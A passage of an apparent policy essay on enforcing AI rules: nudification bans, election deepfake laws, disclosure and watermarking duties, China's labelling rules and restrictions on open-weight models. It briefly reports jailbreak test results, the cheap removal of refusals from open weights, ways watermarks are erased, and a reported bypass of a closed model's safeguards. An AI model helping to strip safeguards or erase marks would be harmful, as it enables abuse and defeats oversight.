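Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material, not if they produce an image by accident or use a poorly protected system for something lawful. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. In that announcement, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, rejected takedown rules and labels as substitutes for a ban, saying that removing content after the harm, or being transparent about it, was "not nearly enough".

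*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most relied on tick-boxes or pop-up warnings for users to confirm that they had consent. Under the EU regulation, a system intended for nudified images should reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A tick-box hardly meets that standard, because anyone can tick it.

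Proving that a site breaks the law is harder than finding the site. To avoid undressing a real person, Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated image to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. But the ban protects identifiable people and the image showed nobody real, so a site could claim that it would have blocked a photograph of an actual person. Mantzarlis therefore suggests that regulators need full access to the sites' image processing, or legal permission to test the sites with photographs that volunteers donate.

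Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras, as NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The comparison is only partly right, because cameras detect violations, and anyone can already find nudification sites with a search engine. The ban lacked an authority able to act against them. Austria had not even named one, according to a press release from Schilling's party, Grüne (2026). The only one of the ten sites that appeared to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law. This fits the idea that enforcement depends most on whether a site is within the authorities' legal reach, though one site proves little.

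Regulators can get around this problem by pressuring the companies that nudification sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites used services from Cloudflare and Google. On the day the ban began, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such tools out of their app stores, search results and social networks. These companies have offices and revenue in Europe, so fines are a credible threat. An audit from the first day cannot show whether this will work, and repeating it after a few months would be a fairer test.

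Minnesota passed a similar ban in 2026 by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI sued in July, arguing that the law infringed free speech. A federal judge has twice refused to suspend the law, most recently on 4 September, so the state can fine companies while the case continues (MPR News, 2026). Mike Masnick of Techdirt despises the apps but called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and predicted that courts would find it unconstitutional. He objects to how much lawful expression the law might cover, and his objection would apply equally if every violation were easy to detect.

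### Election deepfakes in American courts

Political candidates can recognise and report fake videos of themselves as easily as victims of sexual deepfakes can. But making sexual images of someone requires their consent, while mocking or criticising a politician does not. American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and that protection extends to parody and many false statements.

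California passed two laws on materially deceptive election content in 2024. One prohibited people from knowingly distributing it, with malice, in the 120 days before an election. The other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, challenged both. A federal judge suspended most of the first law about two weeks after it took effect, and in August 2025 he ruled against both.

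Both laws failed on grounds that did not depend on whether anyone could detect a deepfake. The first violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) reports that the court blocked much of California's restrictions for that reason. The law on platforms conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

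The judge also objected to the label California required on parody. Its text had to be so large that it would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video. The law formally allowed labeled satire, but a label that size would have ruined the joke as effectively as a ban. The judge thought that people could answer deceptive videos with more speech instead. If so, better detectors might weaken the case for a ban, because a campaign that can quickly expose a fake has less need for the state to suppress it.

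Minnesota's older ban on election deepfakes is still in force, and two separate challenges have so far failed to stop it. The 2023 law makes it a crime to knowingly spread deepfakes meant to influence an election. According to FindLaw, it applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and during the voting period.

| Challenger | Argument | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Franson, a Republican state representative | The ban violates free speech | In February 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend the law because she had waited 16 months to ask |
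| X Corp., the company behind the social network X | The ban conflicts with Section 230 | In December 2025 a judge ruled that X had not shown that the law could harm it in a way that allowed it to sue |
| X Corp. | The ban is vague, too broad and a restriction on political speech | In July 2025 the court put the constitutional claims on hold until the appeal in the other case |

In the appeals court's decision, Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that Franson's delay undercut the urgency that courts expect from someone seeking immediate relief (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (Internet Cases, 2025) reports the decision to put X's constitutional claims on hold. Neither decision settled whether the ban is constitutional. Minnesota's law has survived on procedure, so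 its survival should not count as evidence that courts accept election deepfake bans.

### South Korea's ban before elections

South Korea went further than either state and has kept its ban. Since January 2024, its election law has prohibited campaigning in the 90 days before an election with deepfakes that are hard to tell from reality, even labeled ones. Outside that period, people may use them with a label. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, roughly $35,000.

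The National Election Commission enforces the ban mainly by asking platforms to remove posts. It acted against 388 posts before the parliamentary election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 before the presidential election of June 2025. The increase could mean that more people broke the rule, that officials searched harder, or both. The commission can find many violations, but the share it finds is unknown because these counts exclude the deepfakes it missed.

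The Korean ban has three advantages over a general one. Officials have to watch closely for only three months, they already monitor campaigns for other offences, and candidates have a strong incentive to report fakes of themselves. None of these advantages depends on a reliable deepfake detector. But South Korea restricts campaign speech far more than the United States does, so an American legislature could not simply copy the law.

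### Meta replaced removal with labels

Private platforms do not have to follow the First Amendment, yet Meta also retreated from a deepfake ban for reasons of free expression. The ban, announced in 2020, covered videos that AI had created or altered to make people appear to say things they never said. It did not cover audio alone, videos edited without AI, or fake videos of people doing things they never did.

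Meta refused to remove a real video of Joe Biden that someone had edited so that he seemed to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Its rule banned only videos that were made with AI and showed people saying things they hadn't said. In February 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, agreed that the video complied with the rule but called the rule incoherent. The board asked Meta to focus on the harm it wanted to prevent, however the media was made, and to label manipulated media instead of removing it if it broke no other rule.

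Meta accepted most of this in April 2024. It agreed that its rule was too narrow and that removal unnecessarily restricted expression, and cited a survey in which most people favoured warning labels. In July it stopped removing videos solely for breaking the old rule. It still removed manipulated content that violated other policies, such as those on voter interference and harassment. It could also attach a more prominent label to content especially likely to deceive the public on an important matter.

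Failed detection is a weak explanation for this change because labelling requires detection too. Meta planned to rely on users' disclosures and on signals that AI companies build into their output, but it had acknowledged that it could not yet detect those signals in video and audio from other companies' tools. Within months it reworded its "Made with AI" label after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. But wrongly labelling a photograph does less harm than wrongly removing it, so poor detection may have made labels more attractive even if it did not cause the change.

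The Oversight Board took a different view of sexual deepfakes. In July 2024 it ruled that Meta should remove AI-generated nude images of two female public figures. A label can correct a false belief about what a politician said, but it would not have been enough here, because the harm came not only from people mistaking the images for real ones but also from the loss of privacy when people shared and viewed them.

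### Which bans were really dropped

Of these rule-makers, only Meta chose to loosen its ban. It replaced most of the ban with labels for the same videos, citing free expression and the rule's poor design. A court overruled California's legislature, whose ban had been in force for only about two weeks before the first ruling. Minnesota and South Korea kept their election bans, and the laws on sexual deepfakes became stricter.

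Political pressure probably helps to explain the last of these. A near-unanimous vote like Minnesota's is easier to win for a law against sexual abuse than for one restricting which campaign videos people may share. Election bans from either party also invite the suspicion that those in power are protecting themselves from ridicule.

The difficulty of detecting deepfakes has affected how the laws were written more than whether they survived. Laws on sexual images rely on victims' reports and, increasingly, on duties for the companies that run the tools, so enforcement doesn't require finding AI content among millions of uploads. The two Minnesota cases could provide a clearer comparison because the same detectors are available for both bans. If the courts strike down the state's election ban but uphold its nudification ban, detection would be unlikely to explain the difference.

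## Do disclosure and labelling rules need less enforcement than bans?

A disclosure rule lets people use AI if they report it. To catch people who use AI without reporting it, enforcers have to detect AI use, just as they would under a ban.

Accusations of AI use may even be less reliable under a disclosure rule than under a ban. Suppose 2,000 of a journal's 10,000 submissions are AI-written, and its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the human-written ones. Under a ban, it flags 1,800 papers correctly and 40 wrongly, so about 2% of the flags are wrong. If the journal switches to disclosure and authors report their AI use in 1,500 of the 2,000 papers, the detector correctly flags 450 of the other 500 and still flags 40 human-written papers, so about 8% of the flags are wrong.

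A disclosure rule may still need less enforcement than a ban, because people gain less by breaking it. Suppose AI saves an author ten hours of work, and the penalty for getting caught is as bad as losing 100 hours. A ban deters this author only if the chance of getting caught is above 10%. If the paperwork and editors' suspicion that come with reporting AI use are as bad as losing two hours, a disclosure rule deters the author if the chance is above just 2%. But if editors reject most papers whose authors report using AI, reporting is as bad for the author as giving up AI, and the disclosure rule needs as much detection as the ban.

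Lawmakers have tried to avoid depending on people's honesty by making AI companies mark what their systems produce. The two main techniques are watermarks and signed metadata.

### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several equally good words to choose from, and a watermark biases that choice in a way readers don't notice. One common design works as follows:

1. Before the model writes each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a preferred half and another half. The division looks random and changes from word to word.
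2. The software slightly raises the probability of the preferred words, and the model then chooses as usual.
3. Anyone who has the key can later repeat the divisions for a finished text and count how many of its words were preferred.

Someone writing without the key picks preferred words about half the time. In a 200-word passage, that means about 100 preferred words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If the passage contains 130, then

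z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

A count of 130 is 4.2 standard deviations above the average expected by chance. If the words are independent, about one human passage in 75,000 would reach it. As with ICML's hidden phrases, the result doesn't depend on the writer's style, so people who write plainly or in a second language should face no extra risk of a false accusation.

The evidence weakens quickly in short or edited texts. A 40-word passage with the same share of preferred words, 26 of 40, has a z-score of only 1.9, which about one in 25 human-written passages would reach. If someone rewrites half of the 200-word passage, the expected count of preferred words falls to 115 and the z-score to 2.1. Translation replaces every word and can erase the watermark. Watermarking also requires some freedom in word choice, so it cannot mark a list of prime numbers.

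### How signed metadata works

Images, recordings and document files can also carry a signed record of how they were made. The main standard is C2PA, from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Software that follows the standard writes a statement into the file, for example that AI generated the image, and calculates a short code from the file's contents. It then signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the image or the statement has been altered.

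The signature reveals tampering but not its own removal. *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a newsletter article from March 2026, points out that most social networks strip metadata from uploads and that a screenshot creates a new file without any. Either way, the resulting file looks like one that never had a signature. A watermark in the image itself is harder to remove, so the two techniques work better together.

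Both can also mislead people who trust them too much. The same article describes a Microsoft report that warned of attacks that make a genuine photograph appear synthetic or a fake appear real. The report concluded that no single method could reliably tell AI content from authentic media at scale.

Neither technique covers tools whose makers don't take part. The newsletter cites an audit of 50 generative AI systems that found invisible watermarks in only eight. The audit predates the EU's marking duty, so the number has probably risen. But as long as some generators leave no mark, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a person made something.

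### What the European Union requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required marks and labels for synthetic content since August 2026. It did not replace a ban, since the EU had never prohibited such content in general. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that Article 50 requires transparency and "does not restrict what AI can be used for".

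The law requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to put machine-readable marks in the output and provide a way to detect them. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers must mark the output of new systems, and deployers must label deepfakes and public-interest text |
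| 2 December 2026 | Providers must also mark the output of systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 February 2027 | Providers that signed the EU's code of practice must make their watermark detection work with other companies' |

The maximum fine for violating Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), neither people who use AI for purely personal purposes nor platforms that only host what others made are deployers. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks, but a social network that strips the metadata from an uploaded deepfake does not violate Article 50. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, can require the largest platforms to reduce the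 risks from such content, and it lists prominent labels as one way to do so.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Providers that sign it must normally give images, audio, video and documents both signed metadata and a watermark. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a news media standards body, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short passages need none. The marks should survive compression, cropping, printing and scanning, and paraphrasing, as far as technically feasible.

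A company could also log everything its system writes and compare suspicious texts with the log, which would work even for text without a watermark. The first draft of the code required logging "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields, but the final version makes it optional. Logs create a privacy problem because they store what people asked a system to write.

Signatories must generally let the public check for marks free of charge, but they may restrict checks for text watermarks to verified experts because the results can be unreliable. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that people looking at the content learn nothing from a mark only machines can read. The restriction matters less to universities, because educational organisations are among the experts who can request access under the code. A university could check essays for watermarks,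 though it might have to query several companies' detectors and would still miss students who had thoroughly rewritten the text.

The code's drafters considered requiring detection that works without marks but did not, judging that it was not yet mature enough to meet the law's standards. That judgement is more accurate for the published video detectors than for the best commercial text detectors.

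### When is something AI-generated?

The first draft of the code distinguished "AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content and set different disclosure requirements for each. The second draft dropped the distinction. The Commission called this simplification, but *What Counts as AI-Generated?* argued that it left companies to decide when the duty applied, without any criteria. The guidelines that followed in July answered part of this criticism with examples.

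| Providers need not mark | Providers must mark |
|---|---|
| Corrected grammar and minor stylistic polishing | Rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning |
| Translations | Summaries |
| Photographs with dust spots or red-eye removed | Photographs with people or objects added or removed in a way that changes the meaning |
| Recordings with less background noise | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice |

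The examples cover the easy cases, but a company still has to decide when polishing becomes rewriting. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expected some uncertainty to last until authorities began enforcing the rules. The exception for translations may also leave some AI-written text without a watermark. If a student has one system write an essay in English and another translate it into French, the translation may lose the first system's watermark, and the rules don't require the second system to add its own.

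Published text has a larger exception. A newspaper need not label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling. But readers cannot tell from the article whether anyone did this, so an authority that doubted the newspaper would have to ask for records of the review, much as NeurIPS asked authors for their drafts.

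### China gives platforms and users duties too

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025). They require a visible label and hidden metadata, and they cover more of the steps between generating content and viewing it than Article 50 does.

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
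| AI services | Add machine-readable marks and offer a way to detect them | Add visible labels and metadata |
| Platforms | No duty under Article 50 if they only host content | Verify, display and preserve labels |
| Private users | No duty for purely personal use | Declare AI content that they upload |

The systems also differ in what they reveal about people. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) summarises an article by Yu Yonghe, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, who described labelling as a way to establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. The EU's guidelines tell companies not to process information about the creator for this purpose. Tracing content to a person makes enforcement easier, but it also helps a government find people who publish things it dislikes.

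Chinese authorities have enforced the rules on a large scale. In February 2026 they announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026). In April they punished three AI services, including the video editor CapCut, for not labelling content properly. According to the OECD's summary of press reports, *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), platforms had removed more than 98,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content by May.

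These totals do not show what share of AI content carries a label. They also include people who did more than omit a label, because the February campaign covered invented news and impersonations of public figures. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a review of the first ten months, describes widespread avoidance. Some AI services sold output without a visible watermark as a premium feature, and some left the watermark off by default in their overseas versions. Platforms missed AI videos and wrongly flagged human creators, and users could easily find tools for removing watermarks.

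China therefore still has the detection problem. Its platforms have to look for unlabelled AI content, and they make the same two kinds of error as a university looking for AI-written essays.

### Do people disclose?

In the EU, it is too early to measure compliance, because the grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November, including 103 that signed the section for providers. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude. These are promises to comply, and since the rules took effect nobody has published an audit of how many marks survive on social networks.

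Europe's record with data protection gives some reason to doubt that fines will be common. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, cites official figures showing that only 1.3% of cases under the EU's data protection law ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. The share was 6.84% in Slovakia and 0.03% in the Netherlands. Authorities can settle a case without a fine, so a low rate doesn't prove that they ignored violations. But most authorities considered their resources insufficient, and many countries will need more staff to enforce Article 50 against anyone besides the largest companies.

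When rules rely on people to report their own AI use, many apparently don't, as happened at the cancer journals. Ansari classified disclosure as the main approach in 17 of 55 university policy documents, but also found limited evidence suggesting that many students leave required declarations incomplete.

A student who leaves a declaration incomplete may have forgotten the form, misunderstood it or used no AI, so the omission does not prove concealment. Students who fear that disclosure will bring scrutiny also have a motive to stay silent, even where the rules allow what they did.

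*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes three ways disclosure laws fail. It covers laws on training data, but its categories also apply to labels. A *specification gap* means the law requires information that doesn't serve the law's purpose. For example, viewers can learn from an "AI" label how a video was made, but they may want to know whether the events in it happened. An *enforcement gap* means nobody checks whether the disclosures are accurate. An *impact gap* means even accurate disclosures don't change what companies do or what the public understands. The paper compares these laws to nutrition labelling on food, which is also hard to enforce.

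### What labels do to belief

Experiments suggest that labels affect how people judge both labelled and unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed more than 5,000 Americans a mix of true and false headlines. For some participants, some of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those headlines but increased belief in the false headlines without a warning. This increase disappeared in a second experiment, in which the researchers marked some of the true headlines as verified.

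Those labels were about truth, whereas *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested AI labels on almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision.

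This gives honest publishers a reason not to label. A newspaper that labels an accurate article loses some readers' trust, while a competitor that hides its AI use keeps that trust unless someone catches it. A more specific label, saying that AI only modified the text, might reduce this loss of trust. The EU's code encourages such details but requires only the letters "AI".

People are partly right to trust unlabelled content more. Suppose 30% of the images on a site are AI-made. If the site labels 60% of those, AI images make up 15% of the unlabelled ones, half their share of the whole site. If it labels only 20%, the figure is 26%, and viewers learn almost nothing from a missing label. Viewers rarely know what share of AI images a site labels. The most deceptive images are also likely to be among the unlabelled ones, because people planning fraud have the strongest reason to remove the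 marks that identify an image as AI-made.

### The case for disclosure

Supporters can accept all of this and still prefer disclosure to a ban, partly because it lets honest people use AI openly. A researcher who wants help with English can use AI and report it under a disclosure rule, but under a ban must break the rule or go without. Disclosure offers this benefit even if enforcement is weak, provided editors and examiners don't punish people for what they report.

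Disclosure rules may also establish a norm before anyone can enforce them. The low disclosure rates so far are evidence against this, but not conclusive, because they come from the first few years of these rules and don't show how many people would have used AI secretly under a ban.

A third argument is that disclosure rules make concealment an offence in itself. An author who signs a false statement has deceived the editor, which is easier to condemn than using a chatbot. NeurIPS took advantage of this by rejecting papers at a lower detector score if their authors had declared no AI use. But the editor still needs evidence that the statement is false, and a detector's score is no stronger as evidence of lying than as evidence of using AI. A declaration does give the editor a specific claim that later evidence, such as a draft or a co-author's account, can contradict.

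The strongest argument that disclosure and labelling rules need less enforcement than bans applies only to duties on companies. An inspector can test whether an image generator marks its output by generating a hundred images and checking them for marks. The inspector knows that AI made every image, so a missing mark is clear evidence of a fault and no innocent person can be accused. The inspector can also compress, crop or photograph the images to see which marks survive. These tests don't require searching millions of uploads or judging whether a stranger used AI to write an essay.

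Marking duties on providers therefore need much less detection than a ban on using AI, while disclosure duties on students and authors need nearly as much, unless they have little to lose by disclosing. Marking duties are easier to enforce only when there is a company to inspect and it controls how its system runs. People who run a model on their own computers can use software that leaves out the watermark. For models under free and open-source licences, the EU's code asks signatories only to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks, and it acknowledges that nobody can guarantee users will comply.

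## Can the release of open-weight models be restricted?

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer control how the model runs, because anyone can download them, run the model on their own or rented computers, and change it with further training. Users of a closed model can only send requests to the company's servers.

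Neither the United States nor the European Union has ever had a general ban on releasing weights. In 2026, however, American lawmakers proposed several restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and the US government briefly forced a company to withdraw two closed models.

### Why a release cannot be undone

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can correct it, suspend particular users or switch it off for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot remove the old one from other people's computers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that nobody can recall such a model once it is released. People also adapt open-weight models and share the results. By March 2026, the model-sharing website Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, according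 to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Those derivatives would still work if Alibaba deleted the originals.

Safeguards don't reliably survive a release either. Developers of closed models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests and run filters that check what goes in and comes out. The filters stay on the company's servers, so someone who downloads a model doesn't get them. The refusals are part of the weights, and further training can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, put the cost of removing them from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

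Some open-weight models refuse few malicious requests to begin with. In one test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) cautions that this result applies only to the DeepSeek versions tested.

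### Enforcement before and after release

A government has few companies to watch before a release, because training a model that rivals the best ones is still very expensive. It also needs no special tools to detect a violation, since weights are published openly and everyone can see who published them. But punishment comes too late to reverse the harm, so the rule has to deter every developer.

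A single release is enough to defeat a restriction on open-weight models. Suppose three developers can train a model with some dangerous capability, and each has a 90% chance of withholding the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all three withhold them is 73%. With ten developers, it falls to 35%. A government can threaten only developers within its jurisdiction, and many of the best open-weight models come from China.

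After a release, enforcement means watching the users, but someone who runs a model at home sends no requests to its developer, so no company can notice misuse and close the account. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, pointed out in a 2024 report that takedown requests can still be useful for large or popular models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at only four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Most people who want to use such a model therefore need a cloud company, which a government can identify and fine.

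This advantage weakens as smaller models catch up with what the large ones could do. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The supply of training chips is an obvious candidate.

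### What governments decided

In 2024, the Commerce Department's NTIA considered whether to restrict open weights. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared restricting them, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring, and advised the government to keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It based its advice on its judgement of how large the risk was, not on the difficulty of enforcing a ban.

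California's legislature came closer to a prohibition with *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. At first, the bill would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million.

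The bill would have affected open-weight models most, though it did not single them out. It would have required developers to assess the risks from copies and some modified versions of a model as well as from the original, and to account in their tests for modifications such as the removal of safeguards. A company could have addressed these risks for a closed model by controlling access, but for an open-weight model it would have had to show that the model was acceptably safe even if someone was determined to misuse it.

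The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled. An analysis for the California State Assembly assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. The legislature accepted that nobody could recall a released model, so it applied the restriction before release, when a state could enforce it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so its ban on release never applied to any developer. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He mentioned neither open weights nor any difficulty in catching violators, and he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting. A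 year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but contains no equivalent ban on release.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on the "diffusion" of AI that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted open models because, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, American export law does not cover published information. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced open one. This made sense, since restricting a closed model achieves little if foreigners can download an open one that is as good. But it meant that any developer could have freed more closed models from the licence requirement by publishing the weights of a larger open model.

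Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule, according to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. In May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend the countries it gave less access. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the administration had promised a replacement without specifying its form.

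The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to encourage open models, partly because foreign businesses and researchers might otherwise standardise on another country's models. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from preparing some of the technical documentation it requires for closed models, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained above a compute threshold poses such a risk. It also lets the European Commission demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, the developer could comply by taking down its own copy and asking other websites to do the same, but copies already downloaded would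 remain usable.

### The debate over Chinese models

The question came up again in July 2026 because of Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The Atlantic Council, a think tank that opposed a ban, reported that policymakers had begun considering measures that could effectively cut off American access to Chinese open models.

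Apart from security concerns, some officials wanted to retaliate against Chinese companies that American ones had accused of *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. One option was to put the developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations with which American companies may not trade certain goods or technology without a licence.

American technology companies campaigned against a ban. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter signed by Meta and Microsoft, among others. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it can sell chips to anyone who runs them.

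In August the White House completed a framework under which companies voluntarily submit powerful closed models for review before release. The framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that there was still no broad commercial ban on these models in October. Some government departments had banned their staff from using DeepSeek and other Chinese models, but companies could still use them.

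The proposals before Congress by then mostly concerned what the government itself buys.

| Proposal in 2026 | What it would restrict |
|---|---|
| Draft Senate AI bill, September | Models that the government considers unsafe |
| China FIREWALL Act, October | Federal use or purchase of models from "foreign entities of concern", and of software built on them |
| Senate version of the annual defence bill | Defence Department use of models from ten or so Chinese developers, and of models derived from them |
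| House committees' recommendations, November | Use of Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure |

A Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe AI models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports criticism of American companies that use Chinese models.

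Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* reproduces a CNBC report in which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called a ban on China's open models "ultimately impossible" because their weights are freely available online. That is true of a ban meant to remove the models from the country, but a ban could still stop most large companies from using them, because companies have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them. It would do little to stop criminals, who already break more serious laws.

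Whether such a ban would be worthwhile depends on its purpose. The House committees worried largely about dependence on Chinese models. They compared the models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that American carriers bought despite warnings, and that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. A ban that only law-abiding companies obeyed would do much to prevent such dependence, but would barely reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

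Even a ban on government purchases is hard to enforce, because purchasing officers may not know which models a product is derived from. The Senate's defence bill would cover models substantially derived from restricted ones, including through distillation or by merging several models. But, as the House Homeland Security Committee observed, a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Cursor, a popular American programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi.

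The committees therefore also recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This disclosure rule is meant to make a ban enforceable. It is more likely to work than a student's declaration, because the government can require the list by contract, inspect the supplier's records and withhold payment.

A wider restriction on publishing weights might conflict with the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

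China's own government is best placed to restrict Chinese releases. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links this to concern over the models' hacking abilities, a concern that conflicts with Beijing's policy of spreading Chinese AI as widely as possible.

### A closed model can be withdrawn in an evening

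The United States has more control over closed models than over open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026, it issued Anthropic an export control directive covering the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could no longer give foreign nationals access without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. Because it could not check each user's nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everybody.

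According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

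The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Mythos 5, the more capable model, at first returned only for selected American organisations, Enterprise AI World reported in *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

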